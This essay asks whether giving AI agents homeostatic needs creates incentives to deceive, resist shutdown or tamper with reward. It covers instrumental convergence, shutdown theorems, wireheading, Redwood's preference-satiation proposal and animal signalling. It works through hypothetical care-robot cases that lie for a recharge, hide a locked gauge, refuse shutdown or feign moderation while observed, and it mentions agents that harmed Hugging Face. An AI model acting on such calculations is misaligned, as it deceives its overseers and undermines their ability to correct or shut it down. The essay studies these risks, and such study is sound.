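In *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that alignment is a much less severe problem for present-day AI than many people assume, because large language models don't maintain themselves as organisms do. A living organism has to keep producing and repairing the structures that keep it going, a property biologists call autopoiesis, and this is why some states are good for it and others bad. A language model, in his view, computes when prompted and is otherwise inert, like a hammer on a table. If it says it would resist being switched off, he argues, it is imitating the many stories about rebellious machines in its training text.

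So giving a machine a need to maintain itself would remove part of the reason for this optimism. Discussions of AI and human extinction usually focus on superintelligence, but in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini thinks a more plausible and closer threat is digital systems that acquire the strong agency of living things, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves. On this view, a machine could be a problem without being very clever, as bacteria can.

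Heylighen's reassurance about current systems looks weaker than it did when his essay appeared in March 2026. The hammer comparison suits a chatbot that waits for its user, but an agent's software keeps prompting the model, so the agent can run for days without a person typing anything. Four months after the essay, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did considerable harm without having bodies to maintain. That doesn't refute his main argument, because the same agents might have been worse if they had also been trying to preserve themselves.

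Heylighen suggests checking whether a system has goals of its own by seeing if it tries to maintain itself when threatened. But the coffee-fetching robot described by Ward and colleagues would also resist a threat, only so that it could complete its task. To rule out that motive, a tester would first have to ensure that the coffee would arrive whatever happened to the robot, and then see whether the robot still resisted.

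### Machines that act as if they had feelings

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks the danger begins with what developers teach a model about itself. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) holds that AIs are not conscious and have no underlying motivations, and that language models in particular have "no homeostatic imperatives". The essay's main target is Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a document called a constitution. In it, Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and says it takes the question seriously enough to be cautious.

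Suleyman argues that a model trained on such a text will come to act as though it deserved freedoms and protection. He thinks a system more capable than humanity would already be hard to control, and that one that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He fears what the Hugging Face agents would do if they cared about themselves, and asks readers to imagine that they also believed people had unfairly imprisoned them. Zador thinks those agents cared too little.

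The essay also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. If a company trains a model to express uncertainty about its inner life, the model's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence that it has one. This is a good point, and it applies to any study that asks a language model whether it has needs. Likewise, a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any, so its denials would not be evidence that it has none.

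Suleyman fears teaching a model that it may have interests. This differs from giving it a homeostatic drive, because the model gains no internal quantity to regulate and its reward does not fall when those interests suffer. It is most like describing a need to the model, for example with a line in a prompt about low energy, except that training would make the description a lasting part of the model. Suleyman's argument therefore requires only that beliefs about having interests change behaviour. It would hold even if Heylighen is right that the model is imitating characters from stories, because an agent that plays a wronged prisoner convincingly enough may also try to escape.

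In an August 2025 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Suleyman wanted AI that does not claim to have emotions, to suffer or to wish to live independently of people, because such claims trigger human empathy. A care robot that said it was frightened of running down might get to its charger sooner than one that reported 40 per cent battery. Emotional language would then give the robot a way to influence the man in its care that a plain battery reading would not, and he would find its fear much harder to check than its battery level.

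### Machines that might suffer

In *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, a blogger who writes as The Good Determinist (2026) objects because conscious machines might suffer, not because they might deceive. The blogger starts from the premise that consciousness is neither good nor bad in itself, and that what matters is what a conscious being experiences. Leaving a machine unconscious deprives no one, whereas a conscious machine may suffer, possibly horrifically, and people may have no way of noticing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on work that risks this. The Good Determinist sees no realistic chance that the race to build advanced AI will stop, and proposes instead that developers leave out the functions that seem to come with consciousness in animals.

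Several of those functions appear in the proposals above. The Good Determinist draws on conditions that the philosopher David Chalmers set out in 2023. These include senses that help a body interact with its surroundings and a model of the self in the world that can represent events as good or bad for the system. Man and Damasio's robot would have both. The Good Determinist also suggests that the functions that keep a system intact may produce feeling without any living tissue. A setpoint alone can hardly be enough for feeling, since a thermostat has one and few people worry about its welfare. The objection is therefore stronger against Galus's design, which combines internal sensing with emotion and memory, than against a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery falls to 20 per cent.

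In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, Hoel (2026) goes further and proposes designing AI that would not count as conscious under any present or future theory of consciousness. Hoel argues that engineers can do this without knowing what consciousness is, as long as they deliberately give a system as little potential for it as possible.

The critics disagree about whether consciousness requires a living body. Suleyman thinks it probably does, and The Good Determinist doubts it. If Suleyman is right, a drive in a silicon machine would cause no suffering, and The Good Determinist's reason for leaving it out would no longer apply. Suleyman's worry about control would remain, because a machine can act on a false belief that it suffers.

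### Predictions that experiments can test

Man and Damasio want to give machines a stake in their own survival, and Heylighen and Suleyman agree that current language models don't have one. The two sides disagree about what a machine would do with such a stake, and that disagreement is partly about facts.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents that are vulnerable together to come to care for one another. Researchers can test this in simulation by giving agents needs but not rewarding them for meeting each other's. If the agents help only when they benefit directly, or don't help at all, then designers have to build in the care. A sharper test would check whether an agent that avoids permanent damage to itself also avoids damage that is permanent only for someone else.

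Heylighen and Hossaini give reasons to expect that self-maintenance makes a machine harder to control. If an agent with a need accepts shutdown and misleads people as often as an otherwise identical agent that has only its task, the need has not affected either behavior under those conditions. The result might differ with a more capable agent or a stronger drive.

In The Transmitter, Zador predicts that an agent with a few basic wants would keep refusing to do harm in situations where an agent with only a final round of good-behaviour training would give in, such as when other agents urge it to continue. This is probably the hardest of these predictions to test at present, because it requires a capable system with built-in wants.

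Suleyman predicts that a model that believes it has feelings or rights will be harder to control. Researchers can test this by varying what a model reads or learns about itself and measuring whether it deceives or resists control more. If models that believe they have feelings or rights do so, that would support Suleyman's prediction even if they feel nothing. It would not support Heylighen's claim about real self-maintenance, because the models would still depend on their servers to survive.

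Comparing the honesty of robots with and without a drive cannot show whether a machine suffers. Even if a robot with a drive turned out to be as honest as one without, the objection in The Good Determinist to building it would still apply.

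## Theory: does a need add a reason to lie or to resist shutdown?

### The 2019 dispute over self-preservation

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is the ability to pursue goals and does not itself supply any goals. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems never went through that process, so on this view a machine can be highly intelligent and have no interest in staying alive unless someone builds that interest in.

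The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in a Facebook thread preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple decision problem in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee and a person has a small chance of switching it off. If the agent has a button that disables the person, its best policy includes pressing the button. This is true even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

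The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change. The paper calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They have no setpoint and never reach satiation, so they are not homeostatic drives. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot, which will resist being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he allows for exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that if the idea holds,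 we can predict some of what a rational agent will do without knowing its final goals.

LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on and you can turn it off. He also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, and that designers would have to be stupid to leave out safeguards. Russell answered that Facebook had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful system when it maximised clicks. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent probability of getting machines' values right, whereas Russell was not.

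LeCun's first two replies are reasons not to give a robot a need. A need for charge would not disappear once the robot delivers the coffee, because it returns after every recharge. It would also be one of the hardwired objectives that LeCun considers stronger. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) similarly argues that AI will not develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let it evolve by blind natural selection, and he compares current development to the domestication of animals. But a designer can also install such an instinct on purpose, which is roughly what Man and Damasio propose.

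Russell's side of the argument also has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent can decline to pursue something that would help with one goal because it has other goals too. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that even an agent that prefers to continue cannot resist shutdown unless it can do something that would affect whether it is shut down.

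An agent's task alone can therefore give it a reason to keep running, though other goals may outweigh that reason. A need adds another goal, and a simple case shows how much difference that can make.

### A lie that wins a recharge

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the care robot can get a 10-unit recharge by telling the man something false, but gets none if it tells the truth. If he finds out, which has a 0.2 chance of happening, the robot receives a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty for lying is 200. The robot's need, if it has one, follows the squared drive described earlier, in which reward is the drive before an action minus the drive after it.

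| Agent | Value of the recharge | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Has only a task; the charge raises its chance of finishing a 1,000-point task by 0.5 | 500 | 300 |
| Has only a task, but nothing to do at present | 0 | −200 |
| Idle, with a need, at a deviation of 50 | 900 | 700 |
| Idle, with a need, at a deviation of 10 | 100 | −100 |
| Idle, with a need, already at its setpoint | −100 | −300 |

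The first robot has no drive and still gains by lying, which is the position Russell described. If it also had the need, at a deviation of 50, its gain would rise to 1,200, so the need would strengthen an existing incentive without creating a new one. The second robot fits LeCun's reply, because without a task it has no use for the charge and no reason to lie.

A need can give that idle robot a reason to lie. Under the squared drive, 10 units are worth more than the expected loss of 200 only when the deviation is above 15. The new incentive therefore comes from unmet needs, and a robot that is nearly full has no more incentive to lie than one without a need.

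A met need can remove an incentive to lie. If the charge raised the chance of finishing the task by 0.25, a robot with only the task would gain 50 by lying. A robot with the same task and a need already at its setpoint would lose 50 by lying, because overcharging would lower its payoff by 100.

Keeping the robot charged removes the incentive to lie only if the robot doesn't look ahead. Suppose it is full now but expects a 0.5 chance of being at a deviation of 50 one step later, perhaps because the building has power cuts. By lying now, it could reserve a 10-unit recharge for that moment. The recharge would be worth 900 if needed, or 450 after allowing for the chance that it won't be, or 405 after discounting by 0.9 for the delay. After subtracting the expected loss of 200 from lying, the robot gains 205 by lying while it is full.

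For the same reason, Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals warmed themselves before the cold arrived. If the robot's shortage is eight steps away instead of one, discounting reduces the recharge's value to about 194, and lying no longer benefits the robot. The same is true if the chance of a shortage falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A reliable supply of charge may therefore reduce the incentive to lie more than a full battery does.

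### What shutdown is worth to an agent with a need

A robot that is off has no drive to measure, so the reward formula does not assign a value to shutdown, and the designer has to choose one. Suppose a robot has a deviation of 50 and a drive of 2,500, and does not discount the future. The designer could treat shutdown as bringing the deviation to zero, stop the reward at shutdown, or treat shutdown as a deviation of 100. The last option makes shutdown worse than a flat battery, which is a deviation of 80 for a robot with a setpoint of 80 per cent.

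| How the designer codes shutdown | Value at a deviation of 50 | Value at the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| As a deviation of zero | +2,500 | 0 |
| Reward simply stops | 0 | 0 |
| As a deviation of 100 | −7,500 | −10,000 |

Whether the robot has a reason to resist also depends on what it expects if it stays on. Suppose it expects to recover fully, which is worth 2,500. Under the first coding, shutdown is worth the same as a full recovery. Under the second, the robot loses the 2,500 it would have gained, and under the third, shutdown leaves it 10,000 worse off than staying on. The same hunger drive can therefore make a robot indifferent to shutdown or strongly opposed to it, depending on a separate line of code that sets the value of shutdown.

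The second coding is easy to adopt without noticing, because it applies whenever a simulation ends, as it did when the four-legged animal "died". The robot gets a reward of zero on every later step, just as it would if its drive never changed again, so shutdown in effect freezes the drive at its last value. A robot at its setpoint loses nothing by this, and it gains if it would otherwise have drifted to a deviation of 30 and stayed there. A depleted robot loses if it expects to recover. If it expects to get worse, say from a deviation of 50 to one of 70, shutdown spares it a loss of 2,400.

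In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a related result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. For this agent, death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of zero. If its other rewards are zero or positive, it avoids certain death, and if they are all negative, it seeks death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although in most settings this change leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged.

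Homeostatic reward falls between these two cases, because it is positive while the agent recovers and negative while it declines. Candia-Rivera's version instead penalizes the machine on every step that its condition is out of range, which can make shutdown the better option. If each job earned the robot 40 points but overheated its motors for a penalty of 50, it would lose 10 points per job and do better switched off. A designer who wanted to discourage overheating could end up with a robot that prefers shutdown, or even tries to cause it.

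Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to end itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. They also show that one idealised learning agent becomes ever more confident of surviving, because it can never observe its own death. A large penalty for shutdown might therefore have little effect on an agent that has not yet been shut down.

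A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley applies to agents more generally. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will prevent the press if it prefers staying on and cause the press if it prefers being off. If reward stops at shutdown, a depleted robot will prefer staying on if it expects to recover and being off if it expects to decline.

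Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what the agent learns from a request to shut down. Someone who asks an agent to stop may have seen that the agent is about to do harm, which would give an agent that cares about people a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something horrible it has found on a walk when asked, even though it would like to eat it.

This reply works for agents that care about harm to people or about people's wishes. A homeostatic drive has no term for either, so a request to stop doesn't change the value of the next recharge. If an agent has both the drive and this concern for people, its choice depends on how heavily each is weighted. Suppose reward stops at shutdown, the robot expects a full recharge if it stays on, and complying with the man's request is worth 1,000 to it. At a deviation of 30, it gives up 900 by stopping, so it complies.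 At a deviation of 50, it would give up 2,500, so it has a reason to refuse, which a test on a well-charged robot would miss.

Designers could also try to train the motive away. In work that Thorstad discusses, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small simulated grids to be neutral about how long they ran, while collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. When pressing a button would extend the run, these agents chose roughly at random between a short run and a long one. This neutrality should weaken the motive to stay on, whether that motive comes from a task or a need. Thorstad argues that the drawback is that the agent remains neutral even when a longer run would let it do far more good. For example, a care robot trained this way would have no preference for staying on until after dinner.

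### Whether bounded needs are safer

Some researchers regard the setpoint as a safety feature. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed simulated tests that emphasise bounded, homeostatic goals. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites them for the idea that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions. For example, the care robot loses reward if it charges past its setpoint, so it has a reason to stop.

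Having several needs should make the agent more moderate still. If the drive is the sum of each need's squared distance from its target, one need that is off by 30 adds 900, while three needs that are each off by 10 add only 300 in total. The agent therefore does badly if it neglects one need to perfect another. Once every need is met, it has no further reason to act and may have little to lose from being interrupted.

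A bounded drive also limits how much a robot can gain by lying. For the robot with a setpoint of 80 per cent, a flat battery means a drive of 6,400, so no lie about charging can reduce its drive by more than that. An expected penalty above 6,400 would deter every such lie, provided the robot had no other motive and shutdown carried no extra penalty of its own. The limit helps less with a robot that is good at lying, because the actual penalty has to exceed 32,000 if the man catches one lie in five, and 640,000 if he catches one in a hundred.

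A reward for reducing a drive also prevents one way of accumulating reward without making progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If training leads the agent to value the steps towards shutdown for themselves, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them. Under a homeostatic reward without discounting, an agent loses as much reward moving away from the setpoint as it gains moving back, so repeating the cycle yields no net reward.

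None of this limits how hard an agent will work to protect its supply. The full robot in the example lied because it wanted to stay full. An agent that cares about every future deviation can nearly always reduce the risk a little further, by getting a spare battery or a lock on the charger, and will do so unless the effort is worse for it than the risk it removes. Penalizing effort might not restrain a very capable agent, since it could build a helper without that penalty. Defenders of bounded goals reply that a well-designed agent would take into account any damage the helper did to its other needs.

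They also point out that an agent with bounded needs is easier to predict. You can expect trouble when you keep it from its charger, whereas an agent with an unlimited goal might cooperate for years and then turn on you for a small gain. I think this is the better argument for bounded needs, although it assumes people know what the agent needs and when it is running short.

### Satisfying needs that are cheap to meet

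If unmet or insecure needs create the incentive to lie, developers could promise to meet them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes this for AI systems that pick up unintended preferences in training, such as a desire for high scores. The paper compares these preferences to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. The paper suggests that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control.

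The size of the payment determines how much this improves safety. Suppose the AI values the best cheap outcome at 1, and what it gets if developers catch it misbehaving at 0. Developers choose a payment that the AI values as much as a 0.99 chance of the best outcome. If the AI thinks developers will keep their word with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 0.99*c*. An attempt to take control that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p*, so the AI does better by cooperating as long as *p* is below 0.99*c*.

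An AI that is 90 per cent sure the developers will keep their promise would need at least an 89 per cent chance of success before it rebelled, while one that is only 30 per cent sure would need about a 30 per cent chance. Redwood Research notes that an AI has some reason for doubt, because its developers can influence much of what it believes. Keeping the promise to a care robot would mean charging it on schedule even when this is inconvenient.

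The calculation assumes that all the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy. If 90 per cent of its motivation is easy to satisfy and the other 10 per cent is a desire for power, satisfying the 90 per cent leaves the desire for power as its main motivation. The AI would still be unusually afraid of getting caught, because it could lose what satisfies its other preferences. Redwood Research accepts that the remaining desire for power could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy the easy preferences. It also expects that a satisfied AI might not try as hard, and that training it to try harder might make it more difficult to satisfy.

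Another obstacle is identifying the AI's preferences. The post reports trying a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own but did choose a charity donation when offered one. A robot's built-in need is easier to identify because its designer chose the setpoint.

A growing need makes the proposal riskier in a different way. In Redwood's scheme, an AI loses its payment if developers catch it. If the payment is charge, withholding it makes the robot hungrier, which can increase what it gains by lying. In the worked example, a lie that loses the robot 100 at a deviation of 10 gains it 700 at a deviation of 50. Developers would do better to punish lying by withholding something other than electricity.

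These arguments also assume that people can tell a bounded agent from an unbounded one. An agent that wanted unlimited charge could stop at 80 per cent while anyone was watching. Keeping up the act would take some effort, because the agent would have to work out which needs to display and when. But it would need to drop the act only once, when an opportunity was large enough, so many days of moderate behaviour would be weak evidence that it was really satisfied. Redwood Research has a related worry, that an AI could pass off dangerous behaviour as a harmless quirk once developers become used to accommodating quirks. (Exaggerating a real need is a separate problem.)

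### Tampering with the gauge

The robot could also reduce its drive by altering its battery sensor. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. Omohundro discussed a chess robot whose goal is to maximize a count of its wins, which it can increase without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. For a care robot, that would mean rewarding the battery's actual charge rather than the gauge reading, which is difficult because the robot can measure its charge only through a sensor.

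Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its own inputs before it receives them. An agent whose reward arrives as one of those inputs will set it to the maximum of 1. If it would otherwise earn 0.5 per step on average, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box is there.

The agent then has nothing to gain from its original task, but it can still lose its reward if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau argue that under reasonable conditions, such an agent behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive. Tampering can therefore give an agent that began with no needs a strong motive to resist shutdown.

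A homeostatic agent has a different payoff. Ring and Orseau's agent earns 1 on every step it stays on, so more time always means more reward. If a robot at a deviation of 50 fixes its gauge at the setpoint, it earns 2,500 once and then nothing. If reward stops at shutdown, it has nothing left to lose by being off. (If the designer coded shutdown as a deviation of 100, it has 10,000 to lose and would have good reason to protect itself.)

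A dying battery might not deter an agent from hacking its reward either. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests rewarding an agent partly for its own well-being, such as its battery level. It argues that an ideal agent probably wouldn't take "drugs" by hacking its reward, because it would die and so earn little in the long run. That argument holds if staying alive would have brought more reward. But a robot whose gauge is stuck at 80 per cent while its battery runs flat ends with a measured drive of zero, so it registers no loss.

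*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) states that tampering is always a better strategy than doing the task if tampering brings the maximum reward every time and honest work always brings less. A homeostatic reward need not meet these conditions, because the total relief an agent can collect is capped and a task may add reward beyond that relief.

Metoyer tested whether the cap protects an agent in practice. In a small simulated grid, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs that built up over time and could be relieved by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, with its ideal level at zero, so the starting drive was 0.75 and no agent could earn more than that from relief in one episode. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once.

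The agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. Yet abandoning the task was never the best policy in the layouts that Metoyer checked, because at least one way of solving the task in each layout earned more than the cap of 0.75. In the settings with tampering, the best solution found was to press the reset once or twice and then go on to the goal. The learning algorithm failed to find this solution, and the agents' choices stayed close to random.

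This weakens the case for bounded needs in one respect. Even when a cap on the reward makes tampering a poor substitute for the task, tampering can still ruin an agent's training. The failure was easy to fix, though. When Metoyer penalized the agents 0.1 for each press, every run solved the first task again, but a penalty of 0.01 rescued only 3 of 20 runs. These agents had no one to deceive, so the experiment shows how an easily satisfied need can disrupt learning, but not whether an agent would hide what it had done.

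The care robot would have a reason to hide the fault. Suppose it has locked its gauge at the setpoint while the battery is actually 50 away from it, and the man asks whether the gauge is working. If the robot tells the truth and he repairs the gauge, its measured drive jumps from zero to 2,500. If it expects to lose 200 by lying, it still comes out 2,300 ahead, more than three times what it gained by lying for a recharge. This incentive is new, because a robot with only a task would want the gauge repaired so that it knew when its battery would fail. But if the man repaired the gauge and immediately charged the robot to its setpoint, the robot would have almost nothing to gain by lying.

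## Theory: when an agent gains by misreporting its needs

So far the man has believed whatever the robot told him. If it kept asking to charge early, he would probably start to doubt it, and then even its true requests would help it less. Whether the robot gains by lying depends on how he responds, and his best response depends on how often it lies. Biologists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly by thinking about young birds. A chick knows how hungry it is but its parent doesn't, and the parent would rather not give it more food than it needs.

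### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991 the biologist John Maynard Smith reduced the problem of misreported need to a two-player game. He called it the Sir Philip Sidney game, after the English poet who, lying wounded on a battlefield, is said to have given his water to another wounded man because that man needed it more. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, set out the rules in full. One player, the donor, holds a resource. The other, the beneficiary, is either needy or healthy, and only the beneficiary knows which. The beneficiary can signal for the resource or stay silent, and the donor then gives it or keeps it.

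Natural selection would not favour a donor who got nothing out of giving. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith explains that he therefore made the soldier Sidney's brother. Each player counts the other's outcome as well as its own, multiplied by a number *r*, which for animals is how closely they are related. (This *r* has nothing to do with the reward in the earlier formulas.)

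Suppose the resource raises a needy beneficiary's chance of survival by 0.8 and a healthy one's by 0.2, and giving it away lowers the donor's by 0.3. If sending the signal costs *c*, and the donor gives whenever it is asked, a healthy beneficiary gains by asking when:

0.2 > c + 0.3r

The right-hand side is the price of the signal plus the beneficiary's share in the donor's loss.

| r | Donor's loss, as the beneficiary counts it | Healthy beneficiary's gain from a free lie | Lowest signal cost that keeps it honest |
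|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At each of these costs, a needy beneficiary still gains at least 0.5 by asking, so the donor can take a request as proof of need. The formula doesn't include the chance that the beneficiary is needy, because the signal only has to cost as much as a healthy beneficiary would gain by lying.

The last row applies only if the donor cares more about the beneficiary than the beneficiary cares about the donor. If *r* were zero for both, the donor would never give. With these numbers, the donor gives only if it weights the beneficiary's outcome at more than 0.375 times its own, because 0.375 times 0.8 is 0.3.

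Maynard Smith built the game to illustrate costly signals, but its algebra showed that free signals can be honest too. In this example, a free signal stays honest whenever *r* is above two-thirds. The threshold depends on how much needs vary. If a healthy beneficiary gained 0.1 instead of 0.2, an *r* of just over one-third would be enough. *The limits to cost free signalling of need between relatives* concludes that free signals are likely to be stable only where the least needy gain much less from extra resources than the neediest do.

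### Begging chicks and the shape of a drive

Real chicks vary in how hungry they are. Godfray (1991), in *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents*, showed that the strength of a chick's begging can reflect its need if begging harms the chick and extra food is worth more to a hungrier chick. The harm doesn't have to be greater for chicks that exaggerate their hunger. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, give the example of calls that attract predators equally, whichever chick makes them.

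Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of begging brings a chick one insect but adds a risk that does 3 units of harm, however hungry the chick is. Successive insects are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units to a hungry chick, and 6, 4 and 2 to a fuller one. The hungry chick begs for four minutes and the fuller one for two, so their parent can tell them apart. If begging added no risk, the fuller chick would lose nothing by begging as long as its sibling.

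A squared homeostatic drive meets Godfray's condition about benefits. The care robot's 10-unit recharge was worth 900 at a deviation of 50 but only 100 at a deviation of 10. A fee of 200 on every request, true or false, would therefore deter the nearly full robot but not the depleted one. Under a straight-line drive, the same recharge is worth 10 to both robots. A fee of 5 would deter neither and a fee of 15 would deter both, so no fee could separate real need from pretended need. The designer's choice of exponents therefore helps determine whether the robot's requests can be informative.

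### When signals are too dear or too cheap

An honest signalling system can be stable and still leave both players worse off than they would be without signals. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a signal has the minimum cost, 0.05. If the beneficiary is needy nine times out of ten, Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas show that both players do better when the donor gives every time and nobody signals. The beneficiary avoids the cost of signalling, and the donor seldom wastes the resource. If the beneficiary is needy only half the time, a donor without signals would keep everything, and both players do better with signals. In another version of the game, where both players' conditions vary continuously, Bergstrom and Lachmann find that costly signals leave both worse off than no signals whenever *r* is below about 0.82.

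A care robot that nearly always needs its charge should therefore get it on a schedule, without having to ask. Artificial agents can learn this kind of arrangement themselves. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), reinforcement-learning agents played the game, and each agent's reward included *r* times the other's outcome. In most cases the donor learned to give and the beneficiary learned not to signal. But in the runs presented, the beneficiary was either always needy or never needy, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal, and the result is weak evidence about agents whose needs come and go.

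A signal that costs too little to prevent all lying can still be partly honest. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a "hybrid equilibrium", in which needy beneficiaries always ask, healthy ones sometimes do, and the donor sometimes refuses. If *r* is 0.5, the beneficiary is needy half the time and the signal costs 0.02, then half of healthy beneficiaries ask and the donor grants 40 per cent of requests. A third of all requests are then false. A healthy beneficiary gains 0.05 from a granted request, so its expected gain from lying is 0.02, which equals the cost of the signal.

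If the cost falls to 0.01, a third of requests are still false, but the donor now grants only 20 per cent of all requests. A weak deterrent therefore harms mainly the beneficiaries who are telling the truth. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen games of each kind, with 1,000 starting populations per game. Partial honesty of this sort evolved much more readily than full honesty backed by costly signals.

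### Costly signals or costly lies

Much of this work grew out of the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. Zahavi argued that signals must be costly to be reliable. A peacock's train, for example, is convincing because it is a burden. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, reject this principle completely. On their reading, even the models that made it respectable, including Godfray's, show that signals stay honest because deceiving would harm the signaller more than it helps, however costly honest signals are. They add that decades of fieldwork have produced no unambiguous evidence for the principle.

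Chisausky and colleagues agree that costly signals don't explain honesty in general, but they defend the narrower hypothesis that such signals keep some animals honest. They also describe an honest signal that probably takes very few resources to produce, the facial markings that indicate how well a paper wasp fights. Other wasps punish a weak wasp that has a strong wasp's markings by attacking it more.

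The distinction affects the choice of deterrent. With *r* at zero, the man could impose a fee of 0.2 on every request, which would take away a quarter of what a needy robot gains from an honest request. Or he could check some requests and punish only the false ones. If he catches one lie in ten, the punishment has to be at least 2, and an honest robot loses nothing. Punishing lies also works under a straight-line drive, but a fee does not.

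A fee has another drawback if asking is harder for a robot whose battery is nearly empty, for example because it has to cross the flat to find the man. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, point out that the classic models predict a single honest cost only by assuming that a signal's cost doesn't depend on the signaller's condition.

Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argue that receivers will settle for less reliable signals that are easier to assess when a full assessment takes a lot of time, energy or risk and the extra information is worth little. A man who has to get out of his chair to look at the charger may decide that an occasional false request is less of a nuisance than checking.

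### What chicks, monkeys and drongos do

Biologists widely regard begging as an honest sign of hunger, and *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (2026) describes parents using its intensity to decide how to share out food. The evidence for why begging should be honest is much weaker. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) reports no harm to chicks from begging harder, although Godfray's model requires begging to lower a chick's fitness. (Attracting a predator would do that without affecting the chick's health.) A survey of birds found, in the words of its title, *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, which is a problem for a theory that relies so heavily on *r*. *Begging for control* (Royle, Parker and Hartley, 2002) notes that much of the evidence fits equally well if the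 chicks, not the parents, control who gets the food, in which case begging may be more a way of competing than a report to the parent.

The better evidence for outright deception comes from false alarms. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) hung wooden platforms of banana pieces in an Argentine forest and watched wild tufted capuchin monkeys compete for them. Wheeler counted an alarm call as deceptive only if there was no sign of a threat, no other monkey had called in the previous minute, the caller was not under attack, and the caller called at least twice within three seconds. Wheeler recorded 25 such calls in 499 observations of single monkeys.

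Low-ranking monkeys, which can't push others off a feeding platform, made 24 false alarm calls. The caller was within two metres of the food in 20 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Ten of the calls made at least one other monkey flee, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more to eat.

That is a modest return, partly because listeners have learned to be sceptical. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that capuchins frequently ignore alarms given while they are competing for food. Siberian jays, whose neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at food, respond differently depending on who is calling. When Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays, the birds fled sooner and stayed away longer if the caller was a former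 member of their group than if it was a neighbour or a stranger. Golden snub-nosed monkeys are less careful. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found that the monkeys responded more to alarms when competition was high.

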